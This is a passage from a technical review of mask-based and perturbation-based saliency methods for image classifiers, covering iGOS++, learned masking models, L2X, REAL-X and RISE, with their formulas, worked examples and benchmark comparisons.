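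The detailed masks from iGOS++ exposed a serious fault in a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. For some X-rays, iGOS++ highlighted a printed character in the corner, while Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the chest area. The network still classified the X-ray as COVID-19 when given only the character and a blurred chest. Removing such characters from the data significantly improved the accuracy of classifiers on new X-rays.

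All of these methods require someone to choose the weight of the area penalty. Later researchers avoided this by fixing the mask's area in advance or by optimizing masks of many sizes together. Singh and Namboodiri (2024) take the second approach in *Saliency as a Schedule*. They optimize a ranking of the pixels and turn it into 20 masks that reveal more and more of the picture, so they need no area penalty. When the method uses both deletion and insertion, 200 optimization steps require 8,000 masked pictures. It beat gradient methods and Grad-CAM in most tests on small pictures, but the numerical comparison did not include I-GOS or iGOS++.

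### Masks for models that answer in words

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. Their answers consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there is no single class score to explain. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted iGOS++ by first working out which tokens depend on the picture. For each token they compute

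log P(token, given the picture) − log P(token, given a blurred picture)

with the question and the earlier tokens unchanged. A token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 scores log 8, or about 2.1. One that falls from 0.99 to 0.95 scores 0.04. In an answer naming Leonardo da Vinci as a painter, the later pieces of the name hardly depend on the picture, because the beginning of the name already makes them likely.

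The target score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens above a threshold, excluding the first token of the answer. Xing and colleagues then optimize one mask for both deletion and insertion. An additional penalty that fades during the run stabilizes the early steps. Using one mask took 7.4 seconds per picture, while using separate masks took 19.1 seconds and scored slightly better.

Xing and colleagues tested three families of models on questions that should require looking at a picture. Blurring the picture showed that some answers barely depended on it. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability of the original answer fell by less than 30% on a quarter of the questions in one collection. They dropped questions like these and kept between 34% and 47% of each collection. On the remaining questions, their method had better deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM and two methods designed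 for transformers, but it is the only one of the four that optimizes for both scores.

In a set of 100 questions, the models sometimes answered correctly when the map highlighted an irrelevant region, and sometimes answered wrongly when it highlighted the relevant one. The researchers judged relevance by eye. An odd map could mean that the model used odd evidence or that the optimization had stopped at a poor mask.

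Changing the part of the model that processes pictures had a statistically significant effect on the maps (p = 0.0008), but changing the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121). The second result does not rule out a smaller effect.

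## Networks trained to predict masks, from 2017

Optimizing a mask takes hundreds of passes through the classifier and must be done from scratch for each picture. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network to predict the mask from the picture. Training this network takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per classifier, and each mask then takes a single forward pass.

### Dabkowski and Gal's masking model

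The aim is a mask m whose kept region is both sufficient and destroying. If f is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, training minimizes

λ₁ × TV(m) + λ₂ × (average of m) − log f(inside) + λ₃ × f(outside)^λ₄

where "inside" is the picture with only the kept region visible and "outside" is the picture with that region removed.

- TV(m) is the total-variation penalty, here with squared differences.
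- The average of m penalizes large regions.
- The logarithm rewards a high probability when only the region is visible.
- The last term penalizes any probability that survives the region's removal.

Dabkowski and Gal set λ₃ to 5 and λ₄ to 0.3. Because the exponent λ₄ is small, reducing an already low probability still lowers the loss substantially. Cutting the remaining probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the last term from 1.26 to 0.63, whereas without the exponent it would fall only from 0.05 to 0.005.

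In the invented dog photograph, the face alone scores 0.6 and the rest of the picture scores 0.3, so the last two terms add up to 0.51 + 3.48 = 3.99. The face and body together score 0.8 and the rest scores 0.1, which gives 0.22 + 2.51 = 2.73. Ignoring smoothness, training favours the larger region unless the area penalty for the extra quarter of the picture exceeds 1.26. The paper gives λ₂ as 0.001, so the penalty for keeping the whole picture would be only 0.001. The working version probably scaled this term differently.

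The masking model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid step by step, adding finer features back at each size. The shrinking half, or encoder, is a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. The model makes a mask as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the 224 by 224 picture to get a 7 by 7 grid of features.
2. Look up the class selector, a learned list of numbers for the chosen class. Multiply the features in each cell by a value between 0 and 1 that is high where they match the selector.
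3. Double the size of the grid three times, each time adding the encoder's features of the same size.
4. Compute two numbers, a and b, for each cell of the resulting 56 by 56 grid. The mask value is |a| / (|a| + |b|), so 3 and −1 give 0.75.
5. Enlarge the mask to the size of the picture.

When training always supplied the correct class, the model marked the most prominent object regardless of the class selected. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false class in 30% of cases and, for those cases, applied only the area penalty, which an empty mask minimizes. The trained model marks nothing when asked for an Irish setter in a picture without one.

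The fill also changes at random. Half the time it is a heavily blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise, so the model cannot adapt its masks to one kind of fill.

Dabkowski and Gal trained separate masking models for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. If training used each picture once, each model needed at most 500,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier, not counting passes through the masking model itself. Fong and Vedaldi's optimizer needs about as many to make 1,700 maps. A trained masking model makes more than 100 masks a second on a standard graphics card.

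The table compares maps for GoogLeNet. The crop score is log(a) − log(p), and lower scores are better. Here a is the fraction of the image inside the smallest box that contains the marked region, with values below 0.05 raised to 0.05, and p is the class probability when the classifier sees only that box, enlarged.

| Method | Localisation error (%) | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Centred box covering half the picture | 46.3 | 0.645 |
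| Per-image optimization | 43.1 | not given |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Masking model | 36.9 | 0.318 |
| Box drawn by a person | 0 | 0.284 |

Some of this accuracy may come from the encoder and not from GoogLeNet. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet already has features that help locate objects, and the masking models for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 produced very similar masks. The classifier does make some difference, since the masks for AlexNet were larger and had an error of 39.8%. On CIFAR-10, a masking model with no pre-trained encoder also produced clear masks. Dabkowski and Gal still acknowledge that their model may have its own biases, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone has to verify the additional model.

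### L2X and INVASE

Dabkowski and Gal need the classifier's gradients during training. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, need only its output probabilities. Their method, L2X, trains two new networks together. A selector looks at the whole input and picks k features. A predictor sees only those k features, with zeros everywhere else, and tries to reproduce the classifier's output. Training maximizes the average over inputs of

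sum over classes y of P(y) × log g(y)

where P(y) is the classifier's probability for the whole input and g(y) is the predictor's probability for the masked one. Covert and colleagues describe the predictor as a surrogate for the original model.

L2X is designed to maximize mutual information, which measures how much the selected features reduce uncertainty about the classifier's answer. Computing mutual information directly is impractical, so L2X maximizes a lower bound on it.

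Picking a feature is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so during training the selector makes k soft random draws. Each draw puts almost all its weight on one feature, and each feature's mask value is the largest weight it received in any draw. After training, the k features with the highest scores form the explanation.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 8s. They divided each digit into 49 patches and kept the four that L2X selected. The network classified the four patches the same way as the whole digit in 95.8% of cases. For a network that classifies film reviews, ten words were enough to get the same classification in over 90% of cases, and people who saw only those words agreed with the network 84.4% of the time. On synthetic data, training L2X and then explaining 10,000 inputs took less time than explaining them with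 LIME.

L2X picks the same number of features for every input. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary by adding a fixed penalty for each selected feature. It also adds a third network, the baseline, which receives the whole input. Comparing the predictor's performance with the baseline's makes the selector's training signal less noisy.

### Predictions encoded in masks

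The selector sees the whole input and the predictor learns from the selector's masks, so the selector can learn to signal the class to the predictor through its choice of pixels. Suppose it may keep one pixel of each photograph, the others are replaced with black, and every photograph has a pale wall in both top corners. The selector can use the whole picture to tell dogs from cats, then keep the top left pixel for dogs and the top right pixel for cats. The predictor learns that a pale dot on the left means "dog", and its predictions are always right, but the explanation marks a piece of wall that has nothing to do with recognising dogs.

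Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that joint training rewards selectors that encode the class in their choice of features. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature is penalized, then the best solution keeps at most one feature. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the position of a single visible pixel can encode 784 different messages, and only ten are needed to identify the digit. Allowing up to two pixels gives 307,721 patterns, enough to encode the selector's degree of certainty as well.

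Joint training can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level means heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the heart imaging and the X-ray, then keep only the one it chose. The predictor can detect from this choice whether troponin was abnormal, so the explanation doesn't have to include troponin.

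To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. Because these masks don't depend on the class, EVAL-X cannot learn a code from them. Training a new network on the selector's own masks would not work as a test, because that network could learn the code too.

The following results are for handwritten digits. BASE-X is a joint method that uses the same optimizer as REAL-X, their proposed remedy.

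| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same masks |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the fall may occur because EVAL-X was trained on very different masks, which kept about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340. But one pixel can hardly identify a digit, so a code is by far the best explanation for the 96.0%. The other joint methods are harder to judge. BASE-X clearly used a code for some digits, marking few or no pixels for 1 and 7. INVASE mostly kept the same pixels regardless of the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization.

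The finding does not overturn every L2X result. For the 3s and 8s, Chen and colleagues gave the patches to the original network, which had not been trained with the selector and so could not have learned a code. That test has a different weakness, because the original network had not been trained on masked digits.

### REAL-X and its costs

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning from the selector's masks:

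1. Take a batch of inputs and hide a random half of each one's features, on average.
2. Update the predictor so that it predicts the class better from these randomly masked inputs.
3. Let the selector choose a mask for each input and run the predictor on the result.
4. Update only the selector, to raise the log-probability of the correct class minus a penalty for each feature kept.
5. Repeat. Training the predictor fully before the selector works about equally well.

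In the example with the wall, random masks expose the top left pixel as often for cats as for dogs. The predictor learns no association between this pixel and the class, so keeping the pixel doesn't improve the prediction, and the selector has to keep parts of the animal.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets in which one feature determined which others mattered. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three methods averaged from 2.29 to 3.57. The radiologists judged whether the regions were medically useful, so their rankings don't show whether a network used those regions.

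This remedy has drawbacks. On one synthetic dataset, 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, and REAL-X's predictor was slightly less accurate (70.1% compared with 71.3%). A single predictor also has to handle every possible mask. Because the dataset has only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X, which they train in the same way as REAL-X's predictor, scored the selections only slightly lower than those networks did. The same check is infeasible for images with 784 pixels. In these experiments REAL-X learned from the true labels, so its maps show which features predict the class in the data. To explain an existing classifier, REAL-X would have to be trained on that classifier's outputs.

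### Masks for any classifier

A masking model trained against one fixed classifier can learn patterns that fool only that classifier. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, keep training the classifier as the masks improve. They also want to find all the useful evidence in a picture, whichever classifier might use it. If every picture consisted of two identical images side by side, one classifier could rely on the left image and an equally accurate one on the right, so a map for either classifier would cover only half of the evidence.

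Their procedure alternates between two updates:

1. Train the classifier a little on whole pictures and on pictures with the marked region removed, so that it learns to use whatever evidence the masks have missed.
2. Pick a classifier from a pool of saved earlier versions, choosing the latest half the time. Train the masking model to make this classifier as uncertain as possible about the picture with the marked region removed, with a penalty for large masks.

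Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Lowering only the correct class's probability would be easier, since a mask could make one breed of dog look like another while leaving most of the dog visible. The masking model and the classifier are trained with opposite objectives, so training doesn't reward the masking model for encoding the class in the mask.

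Training with a pool of classifiers gave a localisation error of 36.1%, against 53.5% for the same masking model trained with a fixed classifier. Keeping only the latest classifier gave 36.5%, so nearly all the gain came from continuing to train the classifier rather than from the pool. The fixed-classifier version had no smoothness penalty and was an unusually weak baseline. Dabkowski and Gal had reached 36.7% with a fixed ResNet-50, although their model was given the correct class and this one was not.

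Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, changed one design choice at a time to find out which ones matter. Three clearly improved localisation:

- combining a high score for the marked region with high uncertainty about the rest
- giving the masking model only the classifier's later layers
- continuing to train the classifier

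With a continually trained classifier, a masking model that used only the first of five blocks of layers had an error of 71.9%. The error was 35.2% with only the last block and 33.2% with the last two. Replacing the removed area with generated content did not reduce the error, which was 33.6% with one generator and 38.7% with another. On the standard validation images, the final design had an error of 35.8% with a continually trained classifier and 39.7% with a fixed one.

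These lower errors do not make the classifier-agnostic maps better explanations of a particular network. Phang and colleagues point out that the two versions are suited to different questions, and that the classifier-agnostic one may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. If a network relied only on the left copy in Żołna's example, a map that marked both copies would wrongly include one the network did not use.

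Phang and colleagues also found that training needs few pictures. Ten from each of the 1,000 classes gave an error of 38.5%, only 2.7 percentage points above full training. Using more pictures from fewer classes (125 from each of 100) gave a worse result. Their masking model has only two layers of its own, so the classifier must already have largely located the object.

### One mask per class and direct ranking

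*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that outputs a separate mask for every class in a single pass, so a picture of a cat and a dog needs only one run. The training pictures may contain several labelled objects. The loss rewards correct classification when only the regions selected by the labelled classes' masks are visible, and high entropy in the classifier's output when those regions are hidden. It also penalizes ragged masks and large ones, including any area in masks for absent classes. It sets a minimum and a maximum area for each labelled class's mask, but no exact size.

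To test whether the masks were specific to a class, they measured VGG-16's average probability for "cat" on pictures that contained cats:

| Masks | Whole picture | Cat mask | Dog mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 72.8% | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Trained with Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |

With the older loss, a mask for "dog" still showed most of the cat. Stalder and colleagues had to adapt that loss to their own network because the original design did not suit pictures with several classes. The table therefore compares the losses rather than the original systems.

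*Learn to Rank* presents AHA, a method that trains a mask-predicting network directly on deletion and insertion scores. A ranking changes in jumps, so during training AHA replaces it with a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly first and partly second. AHA ranks the cells of a grid whose size and position change at random, since ranking single pixels would encourage adversarial patterns. After training, it can adjust its output for a single picture in a few gradient steps.

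These results are for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three gradient steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| MDA, which optimizes a ranking for each picture | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
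| TIS, which removes groups of patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |

AHA and MDA both optimize the scores in the table, which gives them an advantage over TIS. The single pass still scores as well as MDA or better, and it is about 850 times faster.

The number of maps needed to make up for the training time is that time divided by the time saved per map. If training AHA took five hours (18,000 seconds) and each map took 13.6 seconds less than with MDA, AHA would need about 1,300 maps to make up for it. Compared with a masking method that takes 0.86 seconds per map, it would need about 21,000. A new or updated classifier requires new training, so someone who wants to explain a few dozen predictions would do better to optimize a mask for each one.

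A network that outputs masks spreads the computation of training across images only if it is reused. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) trains a new small network for every image, which gives close control over the mask's area but takes far longer than a method such as Grad-CAM.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies shared training to a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning. It trains a simple linear estimator to predict how removing random sets of image regions changes the model's confidence. The estimator then converts the model's attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others, into importance scores without further forward passes. It predicts the effect of removing several regions by adding up their scores, so no choice of scores can reproduce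 the case of the two seals, where only removing both has a large effect.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A mask-predicting network does not measure the classifier's score for the masked picture, whereas an optimizer does because it runs the classifier at every step. Dabkowski and Gal's model does not use the classifier after training, and it will output a mask for any picture, however different from its training data.

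Żołna and colleagues tested one kind of unfamiliar input by leaving some ImageNet classes out of training. After training on 800 classes, localization errors were 37.4% to 38.0% for groups of familiar classes and 37.9% to 40.0% for new ones. After training on only 200 classes, the error was 41.3% for the familiar classes and 45.0% to 48.1% for groups of new ones. These results are encouraging for finding objects, but the new classes still contained ordinary photographs from the same collection, and the test did not measure whether the masks showed which parts of a picture a classifier used.

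Pictures that the classifier gets wrong are a greater concern, because people often want explanations for them. Dabkowski and Gal use false labels to train the masking model to output an empty mask for an absent class. If the classifier wrongly reports a street sign, the masking model may mark nothing, although something in the picture caused the mistake. Stalder and colleagues also train with the true labels and assume that the classifier makes few errors on its training pictures. Adversarial pictures could cause a similar failure. Fong and Vedaldi's optimized masks looked abnormal on such pictures, but a masking model with its own encoder might mark the object as usual if the adversarial pattern affects only the classifier.

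A strange mask is also hard to interpret. In one picture of a horse, Stalder and colleagues' mask spread to some bars below the animal, while four other methods highlighted mainly the horse. The classifier may have associated bars with horses, or the mask may have been wrong.

Two extra forward passes, one with only the marked region visible and one with it removed, would give some protection against a bad mask. If the score drops sharply in the first or stays high in the second, the mask has failed for that picture, and the user can optimize a mask for it instead. *Learn to Rank* recommends AHA's extra gradient steps for unfamiliar inputs, but its main results for those steps come from ordinary ImageNet pictures.

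## Averaging over random masks with RISE, 2018

Unlike a mask-predicting network, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs no training. It needs only black-box access to the network being explained. Petsiuk and colleagues run that network on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and average the masks, giving more weight to masks that leave a high target score. The calculation is similar to the one in Bubbles.

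### From an average score to a weighted sum

Suppose a random mask m keeps each pixel with probability p, and let f(m) be the target score for the picture under that mask. RISE defines a pixel's importance S as the average score over all the masks that leave the pixel visible, a summary that Covert and colleagues call "mean when included":

S(pixel) = sum over all masks of f(m) × P(m, given that the pixel is visible)

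The probability in this formula is 0 for a mask that hides the pixel and P(m)/p for a mask that shows it. Since m(pixel) is 0 when the pixel is hidden and 1 when it is visible, we can write both cases as m(pixel) × P(m)/p. This gives

S(pixel) = (1/p) × sum over all masks of f(m) × m(pixel) × P(m)

The whole map is therefore a weighted sum of masks, with the scores as weights. There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them at random and estimates the sum:

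S(pixel) ≈ (1/(N × p)) × sum over the N masks of f(m) × m(pixel)

The invented dog photograph is small enough to calculate exactly. Divide it into face, body and wall, and keep each part with probability 1/2. The eight masks are then equally likely:

| Visible parts | All | Face, body | Face, wall | Face | Body, wall | Body | Wall | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

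The face is visible in four of them, with an average score of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.525 for the body and 0.5 for the wall.

A classifier scores every class on each forward pass, so one set of passes is enough to produce a map for each class. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, a separate implementation of the method, computes these maps together.

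### Making the masks

For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues use these steps:

1. Flip a fair coin for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, to decide whether to keep the cell (1) or remove it (0).
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels, at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
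4. Multiply the picture by this mask, run the network and record the target score.
5. Repeat with new masks, 4,000 in all for VGG16 or 8,000 for ResNet50. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its score, and divide by N × p.

RISE uses 4,000 masks per saliency map for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers chosen by trial. At 500 images a second, a map takes 8 seconds for VGG16 and 16 seconds for ResNet50.

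The size of 256 is 224 plus 32, the width in pixels of one cell when 224 is divided by 7. The extra 32 pixels leave room for the random offset, without which the borders between cells would fall in the same places in every mask. The paper gives the cell size as 32 pixels, but seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are each about 37 pixels wide.

Interpolation avoids sharp edges. The mask value is 0.5 halfway between the centres of a visible cell and a hidden one. Many pixels are therefore only partly visible, and S becomes an average of the scores weighted by how visible the pixel was in each mask. The definition above is exact only for masks of 0s and 1s.

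RISE fills the masked areas with a constant colour. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that RISE applies the mask after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts an average colour from the picture, so a value of 0 stands for that average colour. They also found that a different fill can change the map. In one photograph of a bird, the highlighted part moved from the left wing to the feet.

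### Why the cells are coarse

A 7 by 7 grid has 2^49 possible patterns, while masking each of the 50,176 pixels independently would allow 2^50176. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that the larger set would need more samples and that independent masking could have adversarial effects.

The number of possible mask patterns does not by itself make a random average less accurate, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Single pixels are hard to measure because their effects are so small. If the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 cell contribute equally and their effects add up, each has 1/1,024 of the cell's effect. If the sampling noise stays the same, measuring a pixel's effect with the same relative precision would take about a million (1,024²) times as many masks.

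The map is a sum of smooth masks, so it can show little detail finer than a cell, which is about a seventh of the picture's width.

Sakowicz (2022) tried many settings in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*. Grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave coarse maps that settled quickly, while grids with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless he used more than 10,000 masks. Small cells also make a single mask less likely to show a whole feature, especially when p is low. With very few cells and a low p, some masks are useless because they hide the entire picture. On a 4 by 4 grid with p = 0.125, this happens with more than a tenth of the masks.

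A border between cells can also cut a feature in two. Sakowicz demonstrated this on a picture of several goldfish, using cells he had drawn by hand. When he ran a border through the fish with the highest value, another fish became the most important. RISE's random offsets reduce this problem because the borders move from mask to mask.

### Irrelevant pixels get positive values

In the dog example the wall scored 0.5, two thirds of the face's value, although it hardly affects the prediction. To see why, let H be the average score when the pixel is hidden, and μ the average over all masks. Then μ = p × S + (1 − p) × H, which we can rearrange as

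S = μ + (1 − p) × (S − H)

If a pixel has no effect on the score, S equals H, and the pixel's value on the map is μ. Only differences between pixels' values are informative, and a value of 0.5 cannot be interpreted without knowing μ.

This average varies greatly from picture to picture. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) report in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* that the values ran from 0.016 to 0.023 on one traffic sign's map and from 0.375 to 0.550 on another's. No single threshold could separate important pixels from unimportant ones on both maps.

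They propose mapping S − H instead, which is 0 for an irrelevant pixel and negative for one that lowers the score. This needs no extra forward passes, because the formula above gives S − H = (S − μ)/(1 − p). In the dog example, μ is 0.4375, so the face gets 0.625, the body 0.175 and the wall 0.125. On ImageNet pictures, their corrected maps were close to 0 in the background. In a picture the network classified as "suit", the area near the necktie was negative.

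The correction makes a map easier to read but does not change its accuracy. It subtracts a constant from every pixel and divides the result by a constant, so the ranking of the pixels does not change, and neither do the pointing, deletion and insertion scores.

Sakowicz describes a related effect, in which irrelevant areas gain importance because they are visible at the same time as relevant ones. In his example with a dog and a cat, raising p made an empty cell look more important for "dog". He expects the effect to fade as the number of masks grows, but only the random part fades, and the offset μ remains. When p is 0.9, even a relevant cell's importance exceeds μ by only a tenth of the cell's real effect.

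### Sampling error

The paper on RISE gives no formula for the sampling error, but we can derive one from the estimate. Take one pixel, and let u and s be the mean and standard deviation of the target score over the masks that show it. Each mask adds its score to the pixel's total with probability p, and otherwise adds 0. This contribution has a mean of pu and a mean square of p(s² + u²), so its variance is p(s² + u²) − p²u². Averaging N independent contributions and dividing by p gives

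variance of the estimate = (s² + u²(1 − p)) / (N × p)

The s² term arises because the score also depends on which other parts are visible, and the u² term because the pixel may be visible more or less often than expected. With 8,000 masks and p = 0.5, the expected count is 4,000, but the actual count has a standard deviation of about 45. RISE always divides by 4,000, so it overstates the importance of a pixel visible 4,045 times by about 1%.

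Dividing by the actual count removes this second source of error and leaves a variance of approximately

s² / (N × p)

For example, if u is 0.5 and s is 0.3, 8,000 masks give a standard error of 0.0073 with the fixed divisor and 0.0047 with the actual count. Reaching 0.0047 with the fixed divisor would take about 19,000 masks. For soft masks, the sum of the pixel's mask values takes the place of the count. The Bubbles formula already divides by this sum.

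The fixed divisor can create a pattern in the map even when the network's output does not depend on its input. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 for every input. The correct map is flat, but with 8,000 masks of 0s and 1s, the RISE map would vary randomly from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.0056. Interpolated masks vary less, which reduces this to roughly 0.0037. Subtracting μ does not remove the pattern, because it shifts every pixel equally.

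Facebook's implementation uses the same random seed by default, so running it twice on the same picture gives the same map, and a user may not notice the noise. The user has to change the seed to see how much the map varies. The implementation also divides by N rather than pN, which multiplies every value by p but doesn't change the ranking.

*GeoXplain* (2026), a system for explaining weather-forecasting networks, compared RISE maps from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of masks, a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks implies 0.67 at 1,024, close to the measured 0.68. The same calculation predicts about 0.94 at 8,000 masks. The test covered only a few cases, and a photograph classifier may need more or fewer masks.

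### Pictures with several similar objects

RISE can highlight both seals in the picture of two equally clear seals, where a sliding window fails. Suppose the score is 0.9 if at least one seal is visible and 0 otherwise, and each seal is independently visible in half of the masks. RISE then assigns 0.9 to both seals and 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 to the background.

The contrast shrinks as the number of objects grows. With five goldfish under the same rule, at least one is visible in 31 masks out of 32. Each fish still gets 0.9, but the background gets 0.872, a difference of only 0.028.

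Brunke and colleagues saw this problem in practice. They made three maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using an independent set of 32,768 masks for each map, four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same network. The three maps agreed for only 389 images. That count depends on the threshold they chose, which was the peak of the distribution of distances between maps. A looser threshold would have given a higher count.

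One of the failures was a photograph of several goldfish. Its three maps disagreed at p = 0.5. They agreed at p = 0.1, but only when the number of masks was close to the maximum. Brunke and colleagues suggest that half of the picture almost always shows at least one goldfish, so nearly every mask gets a high score.

The formulas support their explanation. In the example with five fish, lowering p to 0.1 reduces the background's value to 0.37 and raises the contrast to 0.53. The standard error with 32,768 masks also rises, from about 0.005 to between 0.010 and 0.015, but the contrast grows much more. At p = 0.5, dividing by the actual count would also have helped by cutting the background's standard error from 0.005 to about 0.001.

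A low p is not always better, because each pixel is visible in fewer masks and a large object may never be visible enough for the network to recognise it. Brunke and colleagues found no general rule for choosing p or the grid size, and trying several settings multiplies the number of forward passes. They conclude that current perturbation methods should not be used in practice, but their evidence more directly supports recomputing a map with new masks before relying on it.

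### Test results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation pictures, explaining the network's most probable class each time:

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
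| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scores best in every column, but it used by far the most computation. For ResNet50 it ran the network 8,000 times, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The sliding window, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, needed about 440 passes, and Grad-CAM needed one forward and one backward pass. The comparison therefore doesn't show which black-box method is best for a given number of passes. Some researchers also object to the two scores, as a later section explains.

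The averages barely changed when Petsiuk and colleagues repeated the test with new masks. Over three runs, the ResNet50 deletion score had a standard deviation of 0.0005. This is consistent with the unstable maps that Brunke and colleagues found, because errors in single maps largely cancel in an average over thousands of pictures.

Sakowicz repeated the test with the original settings on all 50,000 validation pictures and got different figures. For ResNet50, the deletion score was 0.099, better than the published 0.108, but the insertion score was 0.658, much worse than the published 0.727. He ruled out several possible causes, including lower numerical precision, but did not find the actual cause. His insertion score is below the published figures for all three rival methods, but he did not rerun those methods, and whatever lowered his score for RISE might have lowered theirs too.

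His results also show that RISE does worse on pictures with many objects. For ResNet50, the map's highest point fell on a labelled object in 88.7% of pictures with one object and 75.9% of those with five or more. Smaller objects probably explain part of the drop, because the labelled boxes in the crowded pictures covered slightly less of the picture in total.

In the pointing game, the competing methods all had access to the network's internals:

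| Pointing accuracy (%) | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 76.0 | 37.1 | 65.8 | 30.4 |
| Excitation backprop | 76.9 | 39.5 | 80.9 | 46.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 80.0 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 57.4 |
| CAM | not given | not given | 90.6 | 58.4 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 50.7 | 88.9 | 55.6 |

RISE was the most accurate method for VGG16, with a clear lead on VOC and a small one on COCO. For ResNet50, class activation mapping (CAM) was the most accurate on both datasets. CAM sums the network's last feature maps, weighted by their connections to the chosen class. It needs a single forward pass, but it works only for networks that, like ResNet50, average each of these feature maps just before classification. Anyone with full access to such a network can use CAM to get a slightly better pointing score than RISE's with thousands of times less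 computation.

### Sheep, captions and noisy maps

RISE can suggest why a network made a particular mistake. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 assigned probabilities of 26% to "sheep" and 17% to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. In the photograph of two birds that the network also labelled "person", most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

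Petsiuk and colleagues guess that the training pictures contained few black sheep. The maps locate the evidence for "cow" but cannot confirm this guess, because the animal's shape or pose might also have misled the network. Recolouring the black sheep white and running the network again would be a simple test.

They also applied RISE to a network that writes captions. The target score is the probability of the next word, given the picture and the words so far:

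f = P(next word, given the picture and the earlier words)

The earlier words of the caption stay fixed while the masks change the picture. For a photograph the network had captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", Petsiuk and colleagues made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The method also works with captions the network didn't produce, and they mapped "white" as the first word of one. They present these maps as a small example and give no test scores for them.

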